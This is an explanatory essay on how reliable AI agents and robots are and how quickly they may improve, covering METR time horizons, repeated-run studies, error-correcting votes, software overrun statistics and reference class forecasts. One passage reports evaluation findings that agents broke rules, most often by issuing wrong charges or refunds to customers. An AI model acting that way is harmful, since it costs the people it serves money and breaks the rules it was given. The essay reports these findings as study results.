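METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. The rule of three requires the same number of trials without a failure to support 99% reliability. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks across all lengths, from about a second to more than 20 hours. Many of the new tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on.

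The tasks would need to be almost free of errors as well. If 2% of them were broken, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Good benchmarks can have far more errors than that. A later review of a set of 50 airline customer-service tasks that many researchers have used found mistakes in 24 of them.

METR calculates the 80% horizon from a fitted curve rather than measuring it separately. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. METR's researchers included the 80% horizon somewhat as an afterthought, to check that the trend was robust.

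METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If that is right, agents should gain the later nines quickly. On METR's curve, an agent gains a nine on tasks of a fixed length each time its horizons grow about 14-fold, which is just under four doublings. If every horizon doubles in 3.6 months, the latest reported pace, each nine takes about 14 months. The agent in the example could then do one-hour tasks 99% of the time after 13 months and 99.99% of the time after about three and a half years. By comparison, Karpathy's estimate for Tesla works out at 20 to 30 months per nine, and Brooks allows ten years.

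This forecast extrapolates the curve far beyond the data and assumes that failures on easy tasks keep disappearing. METR also tried a version in which an agent fails at least 0.5% of the time however short the task is, a figure loosely based on research into how often people fail at trivial tasks. In that version, no task is short enough for an agent to reach 99.9% reliability, even if its 50% horizon grows to a year. Part of the long-tail argument is that such a floor exists until somebody addresses the causes of the remaining failures.

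### The November 2026 update

The 50% horizon has grown faster than Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expected. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, but warned against taking the new estimate literally because its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

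*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, using a new suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that agents can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

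The growth rate of agents' time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In its January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Where METR could compare its estimates with measured times, most were within a factor of four, so a task estimated at one day could take four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be 17 hours or 92.

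Agents did worse where no program could check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

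### Tasks that researchers really delegate

A benchmark task comes with complete instructions, and the agent needs no knowledge of earlier conversations or of a company's code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures how agents perform on tasks that the company's researchers gave them in the course of their work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

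| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 0.15 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 0.13 |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months, which researchers would certainly notice, but agents still failed on 54% of the shorter tasks, down from 77%. Some of the gain may come from people learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period.

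If a typical task in each row is near the middle of its range, applying METR's curve to the October results gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra is roughly 18 times as long. Faisal reports that the technology writer Ramez Naam also calculated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI's work, and one of 9 minutes for Google's. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

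Naam's ratios are less certain than they look, partly because Naam had to convert models' scores on a separate index of AI capabilities into METR horizons. Some of the delegated tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would greatly understate its skill. That could explain part of a 30-fold gap, but probably not most of it. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole product instead of running an automatic check.

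Reliability depends on the kind of task as well as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the company's models. An average would understate their reliability on the first kind of task and overstate it on the second.

### Running the same task five times

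An average also doesn't show whether an agent that completed a task once can do it again. Rabanser and colleagues tested this on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team kept only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed names and formats in the data, and made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was and used a separate language model to check for broken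 rules.

| Dimension | What the team measured | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, actions and cost | Little better |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survived faults, format changes and rewording | Most already coped with faults and formats; the latest were modestly better with rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matched its results | Better on average, but on GAIA no better at telling its successes from its failures |
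| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how badly | Markedly fewer violations |

The overall score, which leaves out safety, improved only slightly in 24 months. It rose moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA. The team suggests that consistent behavior is easier in customer service because the setting is more structured. That would fit the experience of robots in factories and homes, but the team notes that differences in difficulty could also explain the gap.

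Most models coped well when a tool stopped working, but many did worse when only the wording of a request changed, as a customer might say "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription." Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem. The most common violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund.

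These scores are not success rates, and it is easy to read too much into the plateau. For a task that an agent passes with frequency p, the outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

and the team averages this over all tasks. An agent that always passes the same six tasks in ten scores 1. An agent that passes every task three times in five scores 0.04, although it also succeeds 60% of the time. But an agent that fails everything scores 1 too, and if it learned to solve each task half the time, its score would fall to 0. Small gains in this score are therefore compatible with large falls in the failure rate, and accuracy did rise a lot over the same two years. The study mainly shows that it has remained hard to predict which runs will fail, which matters most to a company that wants to stop checking them.

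The paper acknowledges that its choice of measures is partly subjective, that each benchmark used only one agent setup, and that the language model judging safety can make mistakes. Where possible, the experiments ran with the randomness in the model's word choice turned off, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the results suggest. The sample is also too small to establish the later nines of reliability. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, and even if all were independent and successful, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.3%.

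### Slips and tasks an agent can't do

In METR's data, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would pass all six of six runs on only one task in 64. This pattern suggests that agents don't fail long tasks mainly because small random slips add up, since the same agent should then pass a given long task on some runs and fail it on others.

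So a large share of the failures came from tasks that this agent couldn't do. Ord's constant risk can still describe the average over many tasks, but it describes individual tasks poorly. Rerunning helps on the third of tasks with mixed results, provided somebody can recognize the good result. For tasks the agent always fails, a company needs a better model or a person.

Errors spread when later work depends on earlier work. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. The Rundown AI reports that a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Many of the results also came with formal versions that a computer could check. Such a checker rejects an invalid step before anyone builds on it.

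Together with Sinha and colleagues' experiments and GPT-5.5's results on chains of software tasks, this suggests that compounding is a real problem that designers can often reduce. But long jobs won't necessarily need proportionately less supervision. METR expects that when an agent needs half as many interventions, the remaining failures will be more complicated and each will take a person longer to fix.

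### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used error correction to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that got each move right 99.99% of the time would make about 105 mistakes, so it would have practically no chance of a perfect run.

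The team gave each move to a fresh call to a language model, which received the current position and the rule for choosing the next move. It repeated the call until one answer led the others by k votes, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the wrong one wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

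With p at 99% and a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 970,000, so a million-move run would still average about one mistake. With a lead of four, the chance falls to about one in 96 million, and the whole run has a 99% chance of containing no mistakes. A little over four calls per move, on average, would thus raise accuracy from 99% to almost 99.999999% per move. The team's system completed every move correctly.

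This works only if someone knows in advance how to split the task into small steps, and if a short message can hold all the information needed for the next step. Each step must also have one right answer that the model gives more often than any wrong one. Converting a million invoices to a new format could meet these conditions. Choosing a research direction does not, because nobody can list the steps beforehand or say which answer is right.

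Voting also can't correct a mistake that every call makes. Suppose that in one position out of every 10,000, the model usually picks the wrong move. More votes would make that move more likely to win, and the run would again contain about 105 errors. These positions are another long tail, and finding them takes the same kind of work as finding a robot's rare failures.

Robots can make less use of the method. A warehouse robot could choose where to grip a box by vote, but voting can't determine what happens when the gripper touches the box. If the robot drops a glass, it can't return to the previous step and vote again.

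### Freelance projects, office work and rewritten code

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The success rate rose 16-fold in about a year, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%, or 0.22 of a nine, where one nine is a tenfold reduction in failures.

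In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When people graded the results against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. These averages resemble the pancake robot's partial credit. The two models score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, so the benchmarks would not have revealed this 17-point gap.

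Agents have done much better at rewriting existing software. In 2026 Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The job covered about 535,000 lines, or nearly 49,000 a day, far more than anybody could read. This was possible because the old program already defined what the new one should do, and automatic tests caught errors. Because the agents could then fix those errors, they didn't need anything close to 99.99% reliability on each line.

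This job would take a person far longer than most of the tasks Epoch's models failed. So a task's length is a poor guide to whether an agent can be trusted with it, unless you also know how much of the result a machine can check.

### How far the robot comparison holds

Agents do much worse in ordinary work than in tests, just as robots do much worse when somebody changes the room. OpenAI's delegated tasks imply a time horizon many times shorter than METR's, and rewording a request can still change the outcome. This part of the lesson from robotics applies well to agents.

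The pace of improvement expected for robots does not carry over so easily to language-model agents. Checking outputs and voting among repeated attempts can add several nines of reliability to some digital jobs without improving the model, and agents' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, are doubling in months. Both advantages shrink outside clean software tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires using a computer by sight than for software and research. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes, compared with about 2 hours for software.

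None of these results reaches the levels of reliability where roboticists say most of the work lies. To measure reliability at those levels, a company could collect 300 varied jobs of about an hour each from its ordinary work, remove any that no person could do, and run every new model on each job ten times, counting any human help as a failure. If METR is right about the trend, the failure rate should fall tenfold about every 14 months, from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%. If it levels off at 1% or 2% while the 50% horizon keeps doubling, agents will have the same trouble eliminating the last rare failures that driverless cars had.

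## Do past schedule overruns predict how long reliability will take?

Past schedule overruns are a poor guide to how long the later nines will take, because they measure how late a team delivered its product, not how often the product then failed. The time older technologies took to go from demonstration to dependable use is more relevant, but it ranges from under two years to more than fifty.

### The ninety-ninety rule

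Programmers have joked for decades that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the last 10% takes the other 90%. Jon Bentley credited the rule to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs in *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a September 1985 magazine column of one-line advice from readers. Bentley printed it as the "Rule of Credibility," but programmers now call it the ninety-ninety rule. The entry *Ninety-Ninety Rule* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, pairs it with a law attributed to the early computer scientist Douglas Hartree, under which the time left until a project is complete tends to become constant.

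The two 90s add up to 180% of the planned time, so a project planned for ten months takes 18. The last tenth of the code takes nine of those months, as much time as the rest of the code.

Cargill's ninety-ninety rule is about finishing the code, while Karpathy's march of nines is about the failures that remain once the features exist. Suppose the warehouse robot's software takes 18 months instead of the planned 10, and the robot then succeeds on 90% of picks. If each further nine takes as much work as the first, and the team stays the same size, reaching 99.99% takes another 54 months. The ninety-ninety rule describes only the eight-month delay, so it can't be used to predict the 54 months.

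Two other sayings in Bentley's column are closer to the long-tail argument. Brian Kernighan, also of Bell Labs, wrote that each new user of a new system uncovers a new class of bugs. Larry Bernstein estimated that a bug takes ten times as much effort to find and fix in the field as in system testing. Bentley told readers to treat all the sayings with some skepticism, and gave no measurements to support Cargill's.

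### How late software projects run

Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied 1,471 IT projects, mostly at public agencies, for *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (2011). On average, projects cost 27% more than planned, but one in six had overruns averaging 200% in cost and almost 70% in time. At Levi Strauss, a new computer system with a budget under $5 million disrupted orders so badly that the company took a $192.5 million charge.

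*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate, which happens to match Cargill's 180%, but it comes from a small number of enormous overruns, including a $1,500 job that cost $425,000. The median project cost what its planners expected, so most projects don't follow the ninety-ninety rule.

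Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns follow a power law. The chance that such a project costs more than x times its estimate is about

(x/2)^(−1.3)

so roughly one in eight costs more than ten times its estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that this happens because the parts of a computer system depend on one another, so a problem in one part spreads to others. The true distribution may be worse, since their data exclude canceled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms they approached took part.

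Delays also follow a power law, but very long ones are rarer. Based on the curve fitted to 962 projects, about a quarter of those that run more than 8% late take more than twice as long as planned, and about one in 170 takes more than ten times as long.

Some forecasts based on this pattern are unjustified. *Double Whammy* (2013) argues that a project 20% over budget at the halfway point can be expected to finish 540% over, because 20 to the power of 2.1 is about 540. Writing 20% as 0.2 gives about 3% instead, so the forecast depends on the units and isn't usable.

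Older surveys found slightly larger typical overruns than Flyvbjerg and Budzier's average of 27%. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen found that 60 to 80% of projects ran over budget or schedule, usually by 30 to 40% in cost or effort. None of those surveys had a procedure to ensure a random sample, and many relied on managers to report their own overruns.

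The most famous figure, an average cost overrun of 189%, is much higher. The Standish Group, a consultancy, reported it in 1994. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, found that Standish had described the number inconsistently, sometimes as a cost of 189% of the estimate, which would be an overrun of only 89%. Standish had also asked executives to share "failure stories" and refused to explain how it chose projects. Three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 had found overruns of about 33%.

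Standish's average then fell from 142% in 1996 to 69% in 1998, and it is hard to believe that projects really improved that much in two years. *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) applied Standish's definitions to 1,211 projects and found that the resulting figures did not reflect how those projects had gone. Predictions of AI delays that use the 189% figure are therefore probably based on a biased sample.

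Delays matter more than costs for the later nines of reliability. *Overspend?* (2013), a study of public-sector IT projects, found that a typical project stayed on budget but took 24% longer than planned. The table applies the published delays to a project planned to take two years.

| Projects | Average or typical delay | Actual length of a two-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| A 1984 survey, in Moløkken and Jørgensen | 22% | 29 months |
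| Typical public projects, in *Overspend?* | 24% | 30 months |
| Runaway public projects, in *Overspend?* | 41% | 34 months |
| Three in four projects, in *Double Whammy* | 55% | 37 months |
| The worst one in six, in Flyvbjerg and Budzier | Almost 70% | 41 months |

Even the last row adds only 17 months, so ordinary delays can't explain why driverless cars took decades. Most of these projects also used familiar technology, and their schedules were measured only up to delivery. A payroll system delivered on time has no schedule overrun, even if it then pays one employee in 100 the wrong amount and so has only two nines of reliability.

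### The outside view

Forecasters can base an estimate on how long similar efforts took instead of relying on a project's plan. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed this approach in the 1970s and called it the outside view (*Intuitive Prediction*, 1977). The inside view builds the forecast from the details of the project.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's favorite example. Kahneman was on a team writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He hadn't considered those teams when he made his own estimate, which was similar to everyone else's. The group carried on and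 finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting:

1. The forecaster chooses a reference class, a set of past projects similar to the new one. It has to be large enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. The forecaster collects the actual outcomes and works out how often each occurred. For the curriculum teams, that means a 40% chance of giving up and a 60% chance of finishing in seven to ten years.
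3. The forecaster places the new project in that distribution, and moves it away from the middle only for a good reason. The curriculum expert saw no such reason, and thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average.

In 2004 the British government adopted the method for large transport projects. Rail projects had cost about 45% more than forecast on average, so a planner with a £100 million estimate would start from about £145 million.

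The method also corrects for forecasters who have a motive to mislead. Flyvbjerg blames bad forecasts partly on honest optimism and partly on people who understate costs to win approval. Robot companies trying to attract investors could be subject to both, but neither affects the past outcomes that the method uses. But forecasters still choose the reference class, so a company selling humanoids can pick technologies that became reliable quickly, while a critic can pick slower ones. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that this choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies, which have few close precedents.

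Karpathy's forecast that AI agents will take a decade is an informal outside view based on his years of watching AI predictions. Like the curriculum expert, he relied on memory, but he didn't list the cases.

### From demonstration to dependable use

Several kinds of technology could serve as the reference class for a robot or agent that has just given a convincing demonstration.

The closest match for a household robot is Brooks's third law, which holds that reaching 99.9% reliability takes at least ten years. But it is one expert's rule and comes without a list of dated cases.

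Waymo opened its driverless car service in Chandler, Arizona, eight years after Brooks's 2012 highway ride and 34 years after Carnegie Mellon's self-driving truck of 1986.

**Safety-critical software.** In 1972 NASA flew a jet whose pilot steered through a digital computer instead of mechanical links. The first airliner with such digital controls, the Airbus A320, entered service 16 years later, in 1988. Flight software failures can kill hundreds of people, so this class is a better comparison for a home robot that could injure someone than for an agent that edits drafts.

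**Software technologies in general.** A 1985 study by Redwine and Riddle, cited in Pfleeger (1998), found that software technologies took 11 to 23 years, and 17 on average, to go from concept to readiness for wide use. The sample included the Unix operating system and the programming language Smalltalk-80, according to Pfleeger's slides. A concept usually comes well before a convincing demonstration, so these figures probably overstate the time from demonstration to readiness for wide use.

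In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English, and the project's promoters expected to solve machine translation within about five years. Canada began translating weather forecasts by machine in the late 1970s. Google launched its general translation service in 2006, and careful users still had to check the results.

**Coding agents.** Karpathy thinks coding agents began to work in December 2025. That is less than two years after SWE-agent fixed 18% of its test bugs in 2024, but nine years after OpenAI released Universe in 2016. Universe tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, and Karpathy, who worked on it, now considers it far too early. Even in December 2025, coding agents were only useful assistants for programmers who checked their work.

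The last column of the table shows when a machine first demonstrated in 2025 would reach the same stage after the same wait.

| Reference class | Dates | Years | After a 2025 demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, with a person checking | 2024 to 2025 | Under 2 | By 2027 |
| Driverless cars, in one suburb | 2012 to 2020 | 8 | 2033 |
| Robot products at 99.9%, by Brooks's rule | Various | At least 10 | 2035 or later |
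| Digital flight controls | 1972 to 1988 | 16 | 2041 |
| Software technologies, from concept | Before 1985 | 11 to 23 | 2036 to 2048 |
| Machine translation of weather forecasts | 1954 to late 1970s | About 23 | About 2048 |
| Machine translation of any text | 1954 to 2006 | 52 | 2077 |

The two rows on translation show how much the operating domain matters. Machines could translate weather forecasts, which use a small vocabulary and a few standard phrases, almost 30 years before a general translation service appeared. A robot that sorts parcels and one that runs a household may need different reference classes even if they use the same model.

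All the technologies in the table also eventually reached some kind of use. In the curriculum example, 40% of the teams gave up, and a forecast based only on the teams that finished would have missed that risk. A fair reference class for driverless-car companies would include failures such as Cruise. For a particular company, the chance of never achieving reliability may matter more than the expected date.

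### Whether AI makes the old classes too slow

AI now does some of the engineering that people did in all the earlier cases. If it makes that work much faster, the dates in the table are too late. Overrun statistics can't show whether AI is speeding up the work, because they compare actual time with planned time. If AI halves both, the overrun stays the same even though the product arrives in half the time.

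A simple calculation shows how much AI could help. Suppose engineering takes a share s of the time from demonstration to dependable use, and AI makes it k times as fast. The rest goes on waiting for rare failures, running safety tests and getting approval, at the old speed. The new duration is then

old duration × (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose a technology would have taken ten years, with engineering making up 60% of that time. If AI makes the engineering five times as fast, the total falls to 5.2 years. Even instant engineering would leave four years. If engineering is 90% of the time, the same fivefold speedup reduces the total to 2.8 years.

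Software agents probably have a larger engineering share than home robots when automatic tests can reveal failures, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. Home robots still have to gain experience in real homes, around real furniture and families. Using more robots shortens the wait for that experience, but somebody has to build and place them. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect faster progress than in the older classes, particularly in software, but nobody has measured s or k for the later nines.

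Recent gains suggest that progress is already faster, but they may not show how long the later nines will take. Agents' time horizons double every few months, and Generalist's robots gained about 1.6 nines in five months. The usual objection is that gains from low scores are weak evidence about the later nines, because a score can triple while failures only halve. This objection is weaker for Generalist, whose robots reached an average of 99% on the chosen tasks. But Brooks and Karpathy expect most of the work to come after 99%, and the older technologies in the table may also have improved quickly before they reached that point.

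### How wide the range is

Reference classes suggest that a company with a detailed plan and familiar technology should expect to take 20 to 50% longer than planned, and should set money aside for the small chance of a far longer delay. For a machine that works among people and can seriously hurt them, the closest classes suggest about 8 to 20 years between a convincing demonstration and dependable use. The low end comes from a driverless service in one suburb, and the high end is Brooks's minimum for 99.99% reliability. A machine convincingly demonstrated in 2025 would therefore become dependable between roughly 2033 and 2045, or sooner if AI speeds up most of the work. For digital work that a person or a program checks, two years can be enough.

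Across all the classes, the wait ranges from under 2 years to 52, and the method doesn't support any single estimate within that range. Karpathy's guess of a decade is reasonable, but so are guesses of five or twenty years.

Even this range may be too narrow, because most of the classes contain only one dated case. If the next technology is equally likely to take any place in the ranking alongside n earlier ones, the chance that it falls between the fastest and the slowest of them is

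(n − 1) / (n + 1)

With the four dated histories of coding agents, driverless cars, flight controls and machine translation, that chance is 60%. Raising it to 90% would take 19 comparable histories. Researchers could collect them by recording when each technology was first convincingly demonstrated, when it reached 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% reliability within a stated operating domain, and whether its developers abandoned it. They could then measure how long each additional nine took, and check whether that time has become shorter since engineers began using AI.
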